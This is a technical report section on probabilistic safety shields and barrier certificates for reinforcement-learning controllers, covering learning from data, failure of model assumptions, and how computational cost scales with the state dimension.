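When a test blocks a proposal, the shield needs another action that passes. Whether one always exists depends on the test:

| Test | Is some action always allowed? |
|---|---|
| PCIS test | Yes inside the set, since the best action has a staying probability of at least 1 − ε; not necessarily after the run has left it |
| Barrier test | Yes in every safe state, by the growth condition |
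| Fixed limit on the least failure probability | No; for the robot with a limit of 0.03, no action passes in b |
| δ-shield | Yes, since the safest action always passes |
| Risk budget | Yes, since the agent can declare β as the next budget and take an action that satisfies β's growth condition |

The barrier test's guarantee covers the whole run, as seen from its start. If the robot with the tight certificate reaches b, its remaining failure probability is 0.2174, far above a tolerance of 0.03. The only action in b still passes the test, because the bound from a already includes the chance of reaching b. A shield with a fixed limit would treat reaching b as an emergency, even though nothing is wrong with its design.

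The backup action has to pass the same test as the proposed actions. Suppose a designer uses the PCIS test for the robot with ε = 0.06 but chooses the action with the least failure probability as the backup. The shield would block careful driving when it is proposed, then execute it as the backup. For a barrier test, the natural backup is the action of the policy for which the designer computed the certificate, since that action satisfies the growth condition at every safe state.

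Heck and colleagues use a backup that keeps as much of the agent's choice as possible. If the agent randomises, the shield removes all but the safest actions and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If the agent proposed none of the safest actions, the shield chooses among them at random. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead blend the proposal with a choice known to be allowed. They give the proposal a weight t between 0 and 1 for which the blend passes the test. Such a weight always exists, because t = 0 leaves only the allowed choice.

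A numerical error can still leave the shield with no action to allow. If the designer rounds the tight certificate's values to the nearest 0.0001, careful driving narrowly fails the growth condition. Fast driving fails it too, so the shield would block both actions in state a. Rounding the values up avoids this.

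## Building shields when the transition probabilities are unknown

The shields described so far need the transition probabilities, or at least bounds on them. A designer who lacks these has to estimate them from recorded transitions, and the estimates may be wrong. The guarantee then involves both the tolerance ε, which limits how often runs fail, and the confidence level η, which is the probability, over the data collected, that the computed set or certificate is valid.

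Suppose the designer of the four-state robot knows which moves are possible but not how likely they are. Of 1,000 careful drives from a, 100 lead to b, and of 1,000 departures from b, 200 end in a crash. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability of an event exceeds its observed share in n trials by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). With confidence 0.995 each, the two true probabilities are therefore at most 0.151 and 0.251. So the probability of a crash if the robot always drives carefully from a is at most 0.043, with overall confidence η = 0.99. The true value is 0.0217. The designer needs more data to show that the robot meets a tolerance of 0.03. With 10,000 records of each kind and the same shares, the bound falls to 0.028.

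If 1,000 robots use a shield with ε = 0.03, the designer should expect up to 30 crashes. With confidence η = 0.99, there is also up to a 1 per cent chance that the data are misleading, which would make the bound invalid for all the robots. Before the data are collected, the probability that a given run will fail is therefore at most ε + (1 − η) = 0.04.

### Estimating the staying probability

Counting works when every state and action occurs often in the data. In a continuous space hardly any state occurs twice, so the designer has to assume something about how different states are related. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* assumes that for every set of states A

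P(A | x, u) = Σ φ_i(x, u) · ν_i(A), summed over i = 1 to d

The designer knows the functions φ_i, called features, but not the ν_i, which spread weight over the possible next states. The dynamics need not be linear. With transitions of this form, the expected value of any function v of the next state is also a weighted sum of the features, so the designer has to estimate only d weights for each v. Every finite MDP has this form if each state–action pair gets its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 otherwise.

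The method runs the value recursion for a fixed set Ω with estimates in place of exact expectations. It starts with v_N = 1 inside Ω and 0 outside. For each earlier step k, it does the following:

1. Take a fresh batch of recorded transitions and label each with v_{k+1}(x′), the estimated staying probability at the state it reached.
2. Fit weights θ to these labels by regularised least squares, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty for large weights.
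3. Subtract a confidence width from the prediction: ℓ_k(x, u) = θᵀφ(x, u) − β · σ(x, u).
4. Let v_k(x) be the highest ℓ_k(x, u) over all actions, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Outside Ω, let it be 0.

Here σ(x, u) = √(φ(x, u)ᵀ V⁻¹ φ(x, u)), where V is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the batch. σ(x, u) is large where the batch contains few similar transitions. The result is the set of states with v_0(x) ≥ 1 − ε.

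The factor β must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ_k, ℓ_k is at most the true expectation of v_{k+1} for all states and actions at once. If the δ_k add up to at most 1 − η, then with probability at least η every v_k is at most the true staying probability. This follows by backward induction, because averaging lower bounds gives a lower bound on the average. Each step needs its own batch, since otherwise the labels would depend on the same random outcomes they are used to predict.

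The subtractions accumulate over the horizon. With one feature per pair, the prediction for the robot is almost exactly the average label, and σ is 1/√(n + 1) for a pair with n records. For 10,000 records per pair in each batch, N = 2 and η = 0.99, the standard formula gives β ≈ 5.4, so the width is 0.054. With Ω = {D, a, b}, the estimated two-step staying probability is 0.87 at a and 0.89 at the dock, compared with true values of 0.98 and 1. The estimate for the dock drops at every step because the method has no information that the dock is absorbing, and it would reach zero within 20 steps. The Hoeffding calculation avoided this loss because the designer knew which moves were possible.

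### Separate data for growing and certifying

The guarantee applies to a set Ω chosen before looking at the data. The search for a PCIS, however, uses the data in every round of the outer loop, which shrinks Ω until the recursion returns the same set. An unsuitable set may therefore pass by chance. If a designer tested 100 unsuitable sets, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of passing by mistake, at least one would pass with probability 0.63. For this reason, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* calls the result of the search a candidate PCIS.

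The designer certifies the candidate using two independent datasets. The search uses only the first, called the grow data. The designer then runs the recursion once more on the second, the certification data, with the candidate as the fixed set. If every state in the candidate still has an estimated staying probability of at least 1 − ε, the designer accepts it. Otherwise the previous shield stays in place. The guarantee for fixed sets applies because the certification data did not influence the choice of candidate.

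An invalid candidate passes this test with probability at most 1 − η, but the share of accepted sets that are valid can be lower than η. If a designer submitted 1,000 candidates at η = 0.99 and all were invalid, up to about ten would be expected to pass, and none of the accepted sets would be valid. The risk of accepting an invalid set can also accumulate over repeated updates. Each update needs new certification data, and after ten updates at η = 0.99, the confidence that no invalid set has passed is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9.

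Independent certification runs need their own copy of the environment, fresh starting states, a separate random seed and a policy fixed in advance. They cannot use the learner's current policy or the current shield, and the learner cannot train on them. The runs therefore need another safeguard, such as the initial shield or a simulator.

The records must also include transitions that leave the safe set. The paper's problem statement defines the dataset as transitions between safe states. Taken literally, that definition would leave out the robot's crashes from b and make b look harmless.

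### Thirty runs of MountainCar

In MountainCar, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The experiment removes the usual limits on the car's motion so that the car can leave the safe set, which covers positions from −1.5 to 0.6 and speeds from −0.07 to 0.07. The shield uses 108 features, with 36 cosine functions for each of the three actions. It filters the actions of two learning agents: a deep Q-network (DQN) and SARSA, an older method, with a linear value estimate. Each agent ran with 30 random seeds, with and without the shield.

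| | DQN without shield | DQN with shield | SARSA without shield | SARSA with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with no unsafe step | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Runs that reached the goal | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The effect on safety is far too large to be due to chance, although 30 safe runs out of 30 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. The effect on reaching the goal is uncertain, because a gap as large as 23 versus 28 would arise about 15 per cent of the time if the shield made no difference. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* attributes SARSA's lower figure to the shield's caution near the edge of the set, where the car needs to build up speed. The safety count covers 4,000 training steps, while the listed budget for DQN is 10,000.

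The experiment shows that the shield can work, but it doesn't test the guarantee. The car's motion is deterministic, so there are no random failures against which to check the tolerance. Deterministic motion also contradicts the linear-MDP assumption when the features are smooth, because the probability of landing in a given region must then change gradually with the state. In MountainCar, a tiny shift in position can change that probability from 0 to 1.

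The paper gives no values of N, ε or η for the experiment. Its confidence width contains a hand-tuned factor, separate from the η of the theory. The theory also subtracts a correction for grid error, which would exceed 60 for these features and this grid, pushing every estimated probability to zero. To keep the notation simple, the paper states its online algorithm for N = 1. Even with ε = 0.0002, applying a one-step guarantee 4,000 times gives a guaranteed staying probability of only 0.45. A longer horizon would not necessarily improve this for an arbitrary agent, because actions that pass the thresholds at successive steps may not together provide an N-step guarantee.

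Finally, the method requires an initial safe set and actions that keep the system inside it with probability at least 1 − ε per step. Someone must know the system well enough to supply both before learning begins.

### Barrier certificates from Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a regression method that predicts a value for each input along with a standard deviation, which is small near the recorded inputs and larger away from them. Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, use it to learn a system in continuous time,

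ẋ = f(x) + g(x) · u

where g is known and f is not. The measurements of f are noisy, but the motion itself is deterministic. They choose a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values of f at two states should be related, and assume that f has a finite norm in the function space that the kernel defines. The norm measures how complicated f is. Under this assumption, f differs from the prediction by at most β standard deviations at every state at once, with a stated probability over the data.

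Jagtap and colleagues take the largest such error and treat it as a disturbance d, as in Prajna's certificates. At every state, some input must keep B from rising whatever the value of d. If the error bound holds, no run reaches an unsafe state. The guarantee therefore has a tolerance of zero, and its only probability is a confidence level.

The paper tests the method on a jet-engine model with two state variables and 35 measurements. The constants in the formula for β are hard to compute, so the paper fixes the error at 0.05 and estimates by simulation that this holds with probability at least 0.9839. It also reports 0.9839 as a lower bound on the probability of staying safe.

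This result has several weaknesses. For 35 measurements, the formula multiplies the standard deviation by more than 1,000 and gives an error of over 30, as large as the dynamics themselves. Checking the error by simulation requires either the true f or a substitute for it, and the theorem supplies neither. The controller picks an input that works for one arbitrary value of d, but the proof requires an input that works for every value. The printed certificate also fails its own conditions. It is about 34 at the starting state (1, −1), where it should be at most 0, and about −315 at the unsafe state (−1, −2.5), where it should be positive.

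Mazouz, Skovbekk and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Permissible Safe Control with Barrier Certificates*, extend the approach to discrete-time systems with random noise, x′ = f(x, u) + w. They know the distribution of the noise w but not f, and they assume a known bound on the norm of f. Their output is a list of permitted controls for each state, which is what a pre-shield needs. They divide the safe set into cells and the controls into intervals, then bound the probability of moving from each cell to every other under each interval. The search starts with all controls permitted:

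1. Find the best piecewise-constant certificate that holds for every control still permitted.
2. If its bound on the failure probability is within the tolerance, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the cell and control interval with the largest expected growth of B, and remove that interval from that cell's list.
4. If a cell has no controls left, report failure. Otherwise, return to step 1.

As with the barrier test, the bound then holds for any agent restricted to the remaining controls.

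Mazouz and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.0001 and a horizon of 100 steps, and report the share of the control range that the shield permits. For a linear system, the share is 88.8 per cent with 500 data points and 91.2 per cent with 2,000, compared with 93.6 per cent when the dynamics are known. For a simplified car that can move in any direction, it is 39.5 per cent with 500 points, 40.1 with 1,000 and 49.5 with 1,500. Better knowledge of the dynamics makes the shield more permissive. In 1,000 simulated runs with randomly chosen permitted controls, the system never left the safe set. This puts the failure probability below 0.003 with 95 per cent confidence, but only the calculation supports the much stricter tolerance of 0.0001.

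The calculation merges learning error and noise into a single set of transition probabilities, as if the error were redrawn at every step. But f is fixed, so if the prediction near some state is off by more than the error bound, it is off on every visit. The resulting 0.9999 is best read as a probability over data and runs together, and the designer cannot separate it into ε and η.

Mazouz and colleagues add that running the algorithm from each cell yields a probabilistic control invariant set. In this report's terms, the cells where it succeeds form part of the maximal probabilistic safe set, because the system may leave them without failing.

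### Certificates learned during training

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aim to train an agent without a single accident. They start from a safe policy that earns little reward. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that the model is calibrated, meaning that the set of next states it predicts always contains the true one.

The certificate h is a neural network that is positive at the start and negative at unsafe states by construction. Training has to ensure the remaining condition, that from any state with h ≥ 0 every predicted next state also has h ≥ 0. The method searches for states that violate this and adjusts the network to correct them. It then repeats a cycle:

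1. Collect data with an exploring agent. If none of its sampled actions keeps h ≥ 0 for every predicted next state, execute the certified policy's action instead.
2. Refit the model to all the data.
3. Retrain h for the current policy, with a penalty for giving up states that it certified before.
4. Improve the policy's reward while keeping it certified by h.

The first step is a post-shield with the certified policy as its backup. As the model improves, its predictions become more precise and h can certify more states, so the agent can explore more.

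Luo and Ma's method had no violations in four training runs on each of four pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state variables. The four competing algorithms had many violations, and those that learn safety from observed accidents had at least 80 unsafe episodes on the simplest task. Soft actor-critic, an ordinary learning algorithm without a shield, earned the highest reward in the two cart-pole tasks. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a hand-designed one, the agent had many violations and earned little reward, so training the certificate matters.

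They state that they do not aim for an end-to-end formal guarantee. Their model is an ensemble of neural networks, and the set of possible next states contains only the networks' average predictions. In a continuous space, the true next state will almost never exactly match one of these few points, so strictly speaking, the calibration assumption fails. The search for violations can also miss some. The method therefore has no confidence level η, and the evidence for it is the absence of accidents in these 16 runs.

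### Certificates from sampled runs

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, do not use a model of the dynamics. They record N runs of a trained policy and label each run safe or unsafe. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, turns each image of the state into a short list of numbers. They then fit two linear certificates to these numbers. One defines a conservative safe region, and the other defines a more permissive one.

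The guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, which solves a problem for N sampled constraints and bounds the probability that the solution violates a new one. The bound depends on the number k of violated samples, the number p of fitted parameters and the accepted error probability δ = 1 − η. It holds only if the sampled runs represent those in deployment.

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, Prashant and Easwaran place the violation probability between 0.11 and 0.41 for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and between 0.21 and 0.48 for a cart-pole. They then continue training each policy from starting states linked to the gap between the two regions. The intervals narrow to between 0.09 and 0.18 for Ant and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the cart-pole. The new intervals describe the retrained policies, so part of the change may come from safer behaviour. Average reward also rose.

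The simplified formula behind these figures is

ε = (m + √(2m · ln(1/δ))) / N, with m = k + p − 1

With one parameter and no violations in 1,000 runs, m is 0 and the formula gives ε = 0, which would mean that no run could fail. The theorem from which the formula is derived gives ε = 0.0069 in this case, so the published intervals may be too optimistic.

These bounds are also wide. If 100 out of 1,000 runs of a fixed policy fail, simple counting puts the failure probability between about 0.07 and 0.14 at the same confidence, without any certificate. The certificates add a map of where the policy is likely to be unsafe, which helps to choose training states. They don't provide a shield with a guarantee, because a shield that replaced actions would change the policy, and the recorded runs would no longer represent the new policy.

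### When the model assumption is false

The confidence level accounts for unlucky data but not for a wrong assumption. Suppose the designer of the robot's shield uses one shared feature for careful driving from a and for the only action in b, because both are slow. The linear-MDP assumption then requires both to have the same outcome probabilities. If nine tenths of the records come from a, 2 per cent of all records end in a crash, and the method predicts a 2 per cent risk for both states, although the true risk in b is 20 per cent. More data only shrink the confidence width around the wrong value. Certification data with the same mix of states don't reveal the mistake, because the certification step uses the same feature.

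Small errors in the transition probabilities weaken finite-horizon guarantees by a limited amount. Suppose that for every state and action, the true probability that the next state lies in any given set differs from the model's by at most ρ. For a certificate with values between 0 and 1, the expected next value is then at most ρ higher than calculated, and the bound on the failure probability becomes B(x₀) + (c + ρ)N. The staying probability of an N-step PCIS falls by at most ρN. With ρ = 0.001 and 50 steps, either guarantee weakens by at most 0.05. Over an infinite horizon, this argument gives no guarantee. The designer also needs to know ρ, and none of these methods estimates it.

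Gaussian processes can hide errors in a similar way. For a fixed kernel, the standard deviation depends on where the designer took measurements but not on the measured values. If f jumps where the vehicle hits a kerb, the predicted uncertainty there is the same as it would be on a smooth road.

The norm assumption fails even in the published tests. Both Gaussian-process papers use the squared-exponential kernel. Every function in this kernel's space has a unique extension beyond the region studied, and that extension tends to zero at large distances. No nonzero polynomial does this, so the space excludes the polynomial dynamics of the jet engine and the linear system. It excludes the simplified car's dynamics for the same reason. Functions in the space can approximate all these dynamics arbitrarily closely on a bounded region, but their norms grow as the approximation improves, and so does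 the error bound that depends on the norm.

| Method | What it certifies | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* | An N-step PCIS with tolerance ε and confidence η | The set may contain states with a much higher risk, and certification data may not reveal it |
| Jagtap and colleagues | No run ever reaches an unsafe state, with a stated confidence | The true error may exceed the allowed disturbance, and B may then rise until the system reaches an unsafe state |
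| Mazouz and colleagues | Every agent restricted to the permitted controls stays safe for N steps with a stated probability | The transition bounds may exclude the true probabilities, and the shield may permit controls that it should have removed |
| Luo and Ma | Every state with h ≥ 0 is safe under the certified policy, if the model is calibrated | The networks may agree on a wrong prediction, and the shield then allows the action |
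| Prashant and Easwaran | Bounds on how often one trained policy breaks the safety rule | New conditions in deployment can raise the rate above the bound without any change in the policy |

A designer can test a finished shield without a model by counting failures in new runs. To show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure per run is at most 0.02, 228 independent runs without a failure are enough, because 0.98^228 is just under 0.01. Lowering the bound to 0.0001 takes about 46,000 such runs. The result applies only to the agent and the conditions in the test, so the designer has to repeat the test whenever either changes.

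## How the cost grows with the state space

A shield requires computation before deployment, memory, and time to check each proposed action. A table of allowed actions may take days to compute, but each lookup is then almost instant. A shield that predicts future states at every step needs much less preparation but may respond too slowly for a fast vehicle.

| Shield | Computation in advance | Memory | Work per decision |
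|---|---|---|---|
| Table over a grid, from a PCIS or a piecewise-constant certificate | Exponential in the number of state variables | Exponential | One lookup |
| Polynomial certificate of fixed degree | Polynomial in the number of state variables | Polynomial | Evaluate a polynomial for each action |
| Neural certificate | Training, then a check that is exponential if it uses a grid | The network's weights | Average the network over the noise for each action |

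### Finite models

For a finite MDP, Gao and colleagues state that computing an N-step PCIS takes time of order

|Q|² · (N|U| + 1)

where |Q| is the number of states in the region and |U| the number of actions. One factor of |Q| is the largest possible number of rounds in the outer loop. The rest, |Q| · (N|U| + 1), is the largest possible number of inequalities in the linear programme for each round.

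The formula optimistically assumes that solving a linear programme takes time proportional to the number of inequalities. Each inequality can have a term for every state, so just reading the programme can take about N|U||Q|² operations. The value recursion gives the same probabilities with about N|U||Q|b multiplications per round, where b is the largest number of states an action can lead to. For a robot on a grid, b may be 3. With normally distributed noise, every cell can lead to every other, so b equals |Q| and all rounds together can take on the order of N|U||Q|³ multiplications.

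The number of rounds is usually far below |Q|. Gao and colleagues needed 8 rounds for their linear system and 2 for their mobile robot. A battery that loses one unit of charge per step is a worst case. With N = 1, each round removes only the lowest remaining charge level, so a battery with 1,000 levels takes 1,000 rounds.

For an infinite horizon, the mixed-integer programme has one binary variable per state and action. The mobile robot needs at most 256, but a model with 10,000 states and 10 actions needs 100,000. Gao and colleagues note that such programmes are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time. Omidi and colleagues use a linear programme, which can be solved in polynomial time.

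### Grids over continuous states

With 100 cells per state variable, the finite model of a continuous system grows as follows, at 8 bytes per number:

| State variables | Cells | One value per cell | All transition probabilities for one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 800 bytes | 80 kilobytes |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes | 800 megabytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes | 8 terabytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 800 megabytes | 80,000 terabytes |
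| 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes | 8 · 10¹² terabytes |

A program can avoid storing the transition probabilities. If the noise is independent in each variable and the cells are boxes, the probability of reaching a cell is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, which the program can recompute when needed. It can also skip very unlikely moves. Suppose each variable ranges over an interval of length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1/30. Four standard deviations on either side then cover about 27 of the 100 cells in each dimension, which leaves 729 cells to consider in two dimensions and about 390 million in six. The program must also store a value for each cell, or 10¹² values in six dimensions.

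This growth remains when the dynamics are estimated from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* evaluates its recursion on a lattice of states with spacing δ_x and subtracts d · L_φ · δ_x from the estimated staying probability at every step, where d is the number of features and L_φ bounds how fast each feature changes. The MountainCar experiment uses 36 cosine functions per action, from six frequencies for each of the two state variables. With six state variables, the same construction would need 6⁶ = 46,656 functions per action, or about 140,000 for three actions. The matrix in the least-squares fit would then occupy about 157 gigabytes, and computing each confidence width would take about 20 billion multiplications.

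### The spacing that a proof requires

A grid with 100 cells per variable may still be too coarse for a guarantee. For the two-dimensional linear system of Gao and colleagues, an earlier estimate put the required cell width below 0.000004. It used only the slope of the noise density, but the dynamics also matter because they can push neighbouring states apart. The matrix A in

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

stretches the distance between two states by a factor of up to 1.947, its largest singular value. With the correctly normalised density, the smallest valid constant is

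L = 1.947 · e^(−1/2)/(2πσ³) ≈ 5,075

for σ = 1/30. The region has area 1 and the horizon is 5, so

τ₀ = 4 · 5 · 5,075 = 101,500

The error τ₀δ stays below the tolerance of 0.20 only if δ is below about 0.000002. The density is missing a factor of 900, and without that factor the limit would appear to be about 0.0018, which an ordinary computer could handle.

Here δ limits the diagonal of a cell, so the region would need about 5 · 10¹¹ square cells. The inputs run from −0.1 to 0.1 and need the same spacing, so there would be about 100,000 of them. Even if the program included only moves within four standard deviations, one step of the recursion would take roughly 2 · 10²⁷ multiplications, or about 60 years at 10¹⁸ multiplications per second.

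Adding state variables requires even finer spacing. For normal noise with σ = 1/30 in a region of volume 1, each additional variable multiplies the steepest slope of the density by 1/(σ√(2π)), about 12. A six-dimensional system with the same horizon and tolerance would need more than 10⁵⁸ cells, each narrower than 2 · 10⁻¹⁰.

The bound is so large because it multiplies the steepest slope by the whole area, as if the density were that steep everywhere. A sharper estimate uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ in every direction and means a distance h apart, their total variation distance is at most

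h/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 12h

Because the recursion's values lie between 0 and 1, moving the mean by h changes an expected value by at most this amount. Rounding the state and the input moves the mean by at most (1.947 + 1.414)δ, where 1.414 is the length of B. If the program also uses the exact probability of reaching each cell, the error is at most about 40δ per step and 201δ over five steps. The spacing then only needs to be below about 0.001, which requires about two million cells and 200 inputs.

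At ten billion multiplications per second, a direct calculation would take about eight hours per round. But this spacing uses up the whole tolerance, leaving none for the system's own risk. Halving the spacing would free half the tolerance but take 32 times as long, about 11 days per round.

The sharper bound also removes the factor of 12 per variable, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. In six dimensions, a cell with a diagonal of 0.001 has sides of about 0.0004, so a region of volume 1 needs about 2 · 10²⁰ cells.

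### Polynomial certificates

A sum-of-squares search has no grid. Its cost depends on the number of monomials, which are products of powers of the state variables. To test a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, the solver needs a square matrix with one row for each monomial of degree up to d. The number of rows is

C(n + d, d) = (n + d)!/(n! · d!)

If the dynamics are linear, the growth condition has the same degree as B, and the sizes are:

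| State variables | Matrix side, degree 4 | Matrix side, degree 8 | Coefficients of B, degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 15 | 70 | 495 |
| 6 | 28 | 210 | 3,003 |
| 10 | 66 | 1,001 | 43,758 |

With ten variables, the problem is small at degree 4 but demanding at degree 8. Interior-point solvers, the standard kind for semidefinite programmes, repeatedly solve a linear system with about one equation per coefficient. At degree 8, this system has 43,758 rows and takes 15 gigabytes to store in full. The finished certificate takes only 350 kilobytes, so it could run on a much smaller computer than the one used to compute it.

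Nonlinear dynamics raise the degree of the growth condition. If the next state is a cubic polynomial of the current one, a certificate of degree 4 leads to a growth condition of degree 12. For ten variables, the matrix grows from 66 × 66 to 8,008 × 8,008, and the solver's linear system would need more than 3 terabytes of memory.

The amount of computation grows polynomially with n only for a fixed degree, and a low-degree certificate may prove only a weak safety bound. In the two-dimensional test by Mazouz and colleagues, a polynomial needed degree 36 to match a piecewise-constant certificate with 64 cells. The matrix for degree 36 has 190 rows in two dimensions but about 13 million in ten. If the 64 cells are spread evenly, there are eight per variable, and the same division in ten dimensions would give about a billion cells. A polynomial certificate is therefore most useful in high dimensions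 when a simple function is enough, for example for a stable system that starts far from the edge of a round or box-shaped safe set.

### Checking a neural certificate

Adding an input to a neural network adds only a few weights, so storing and evaluating the network takes little memory and computation even in high dimensions. But the check before deployment has to cover every state, and if it uses a grid, the computation again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

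Žikelić and colleagues check V at grid points and use Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. Suppose V changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the controller are both 1. If a state is within τ of a grid point, its value of V differs from the grid point's by at most 2τ, and its expected next value differs by at most 2 · 1 · (1 + 1) · τ = 4τ. If V decreases on average by just over 0.06 at every grid point, a τ of 0.01 is therefore small enough to guarantee that V decreases on average at the states in between. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, a region with sides of length 1 needs 50 grid points per variable.

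| State variables | Grid points | Time at a million points per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 1.6 · 10¹⁰ | 4 hours |
| 10 | 9.8 · 10¹⁶ | 3,100 years |

Computing the expected next value adds to this computation if the checker also divides the noise into cells. With ten cells for each of six noise variables, every grid point takes a million evaluations.

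Smaller Lipschitz constants allow a coarser grid. In the example, halving only the constant of V doubles the allowed τ, which reduces the number of points 64-fold in six dimensions. Mathiesen and colleagues instead split only the cells where the certificate might be worst, which saves work if most of the region has a comfortable margin. In the worst case, the number of cells is still exponential in the dimension. Testing random states would avoid the grid, but it could miss a small region where the certificate fails.

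### Dividing the system into parts

If a system consists of independent parts, a designer can analyse each part separately. With each variable divided into 100 intervals, three independent subsystems of two variables each need 3 · 10⁴ cells in total, whereas a joint grid would need 10¹².

If B₁, …, B_m certify the parts of a system with drift allowances c₁, …, c_m, and in every joint state some joint action satisfies all the growth conditions at once, then the sum B₁ + … + B_m certifies the whole system. The sum is non-negative, it is at least 1 whenever any part is unsafe, and its expected value grows by at most c₁ + … + c_m per step.

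For example, ten copies of the four-state robot have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states, but their ten tight certificates contain only 40 numbers. The sum of these certificates proves that the probability of at least one robot crashing is at most 10/46, about 0.217. Under careful driving, the exact probability is 1 − (45/46)¹⁰, about 0.197. Similarly, if the parts of a system are independent and have PCISs with tolerances ε₁, …, ε_m, the system stays in the combined set with probability at least (1 − ε₁) · … · (1 − ε_m). Keeping the whole system within a fixed tolerance therefore requires a much stricter tolerance for each part.

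When the parts affect each other, the designer can treat the rest of the system as a disturbance and assume its worst effect. Suppose careful driving leads a robot to b with probability 0.1 on a clear road and 0.15 when another robot is stuck. A separate certificate has to use 0.15 at every step. The lowest bound from a then solves f = 0.15 · (0.2 + 0.8f), which gives 0.034 instead of 0.022. This bound is valid but pessimistic if robots are seldom stuck. The separate certificates also do not cover collisions between robots, because a collision is not an unsafe state in any single robot's model.

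In the Pac-Man maze with four ghosts, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute a shield with a ten-step horizon, even though they analysed one ghost at a time and combined the results during play. Minimising the risk from each ghost separately can also understate the combined risk, because the player must choose one action against all of them. Suppose the player stands in a corridor with a ghost at each end. Against the left ghost alone, the player can escape to the right, and against the right ghost alone, to the left. Both separate risks are zero, but the player is caught between the two ghosts. Adding the separate risks gives a valid bound only if the same policy achieves all of them.

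### Compact tables

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) presents a tool that reduces the memory a finished grid shield takes up. The tool is part of the Uppaal model checker and computes classical shields for systems that combine discrete modes with continuous motion. It divides the state space into rectangular cells and uses simulation to find which cells can follow each cell. It then solves the game against the environment and lists the allowed actions for every cell.

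Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the tool merges them into larger boxes. Starting from one cell, it extends a box in one direction at a time. An extension must contain only cells with the same allowed actions, must not overlap a finished box, and must not split any remaining region into pieces that no longer form a single box. The tool then turns the boxes into a decision tree, which finds the box containing a given state by comparing one state variable with a threshold at each branch. The tree allows exactly the same actions as the original table.

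| Model | Time to compute the shield | Cells | Time to merge | Boxes after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 53 s | 2,972 |
| Voltage converter | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 21 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 82 s | 40,000 | 1.5 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 s | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

The ball's shield becomes about 480 times smaller. A balanced tree with 2,972 boxes needs about 12 comparisons per decision, which suits a small embedded processor. But the tool must compute the full table before it can merge anything, so merging slightly lengthens the advance computation. The number of cells also doesn't predict the running time well. The voltage converter took about 70 times as long per cell as the ball, partly because the tool simulated each of the converter's sampled states 20 times to capture the noise.

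A better choice of state variables reduces the computation as well. The ball's state is its height p and velocity v, and a coarse grid in these variables may leave no allowed action at all. Brorholt and colleagues replace the height with the ball's mechanical energy per unit of mass,

e = 9.81p + v²/2

which stays constant while the ball is in the air. A grid of 1,300 cells is then enough. The computation takes 5 seconds instead of 218, and merging leaves 79 boxes. The designer has to know the physics well enough to find such a quantity.

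Variables that don't affect safety can also be left out of the grid. For the ball, these are a running cost and a clock that is always zero when the player acts. Omitting a relevant variable would make the shield unsound, because the tool fixes every omitted variable at its initial value.

Using simulation means losing the proof of safety. The theorem behind the classical shield requires every possible move between cells to be included, but the tool includes only the moves that occurred in its simulations. If an outcome has probability 0.001 from every sampled state, running 20 simulations from each of nine samples will produce it only about 16 per cent of the time. The tool also accepts unbounded noise, for which an exact classical shield may not exist. In such a case, its output is closer to a probabilistic shield with an unknown tolerance.

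Brorholt and colleagues therefore test the finished shields statistically. All 10,000 runs for each model were safe, so the failure probability per run is below 0.00053 with 99 per cent confidence. (The caption of their results gives a safety level of 99.47 per cent, but the interval they report for the ball implies 99.947 per cent.) Each run of the ball lasted 120 seconds, or about 1,200 decisions. The test covers only the agents that produced the runs, and a different agent could reach states where the simulation missed a dangerous move.

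### Computing the shield during operation

A designer can compute the shield while the system runs instead of computing it for every state in advance. From the current state, the shield builds an MDP of everything that can happen in the next h steps, calculates the risk of each available action, and blocks those that are too risky. For example, while a robot drives along a corridor, the shield can evaluate the choices at the next junction.

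The amount of computation then depends on how far the system can move in h steps, not on the size of the whole state space. For example, a robot and one other vehicle on a map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells have 10¹² joint positions. If each moves at most one cell per step in one of four directions, each can reach at most 221 cells within ten steps. The shield therefore has to evaluate at most 221² = 48,841 joint positions, however large the map is.

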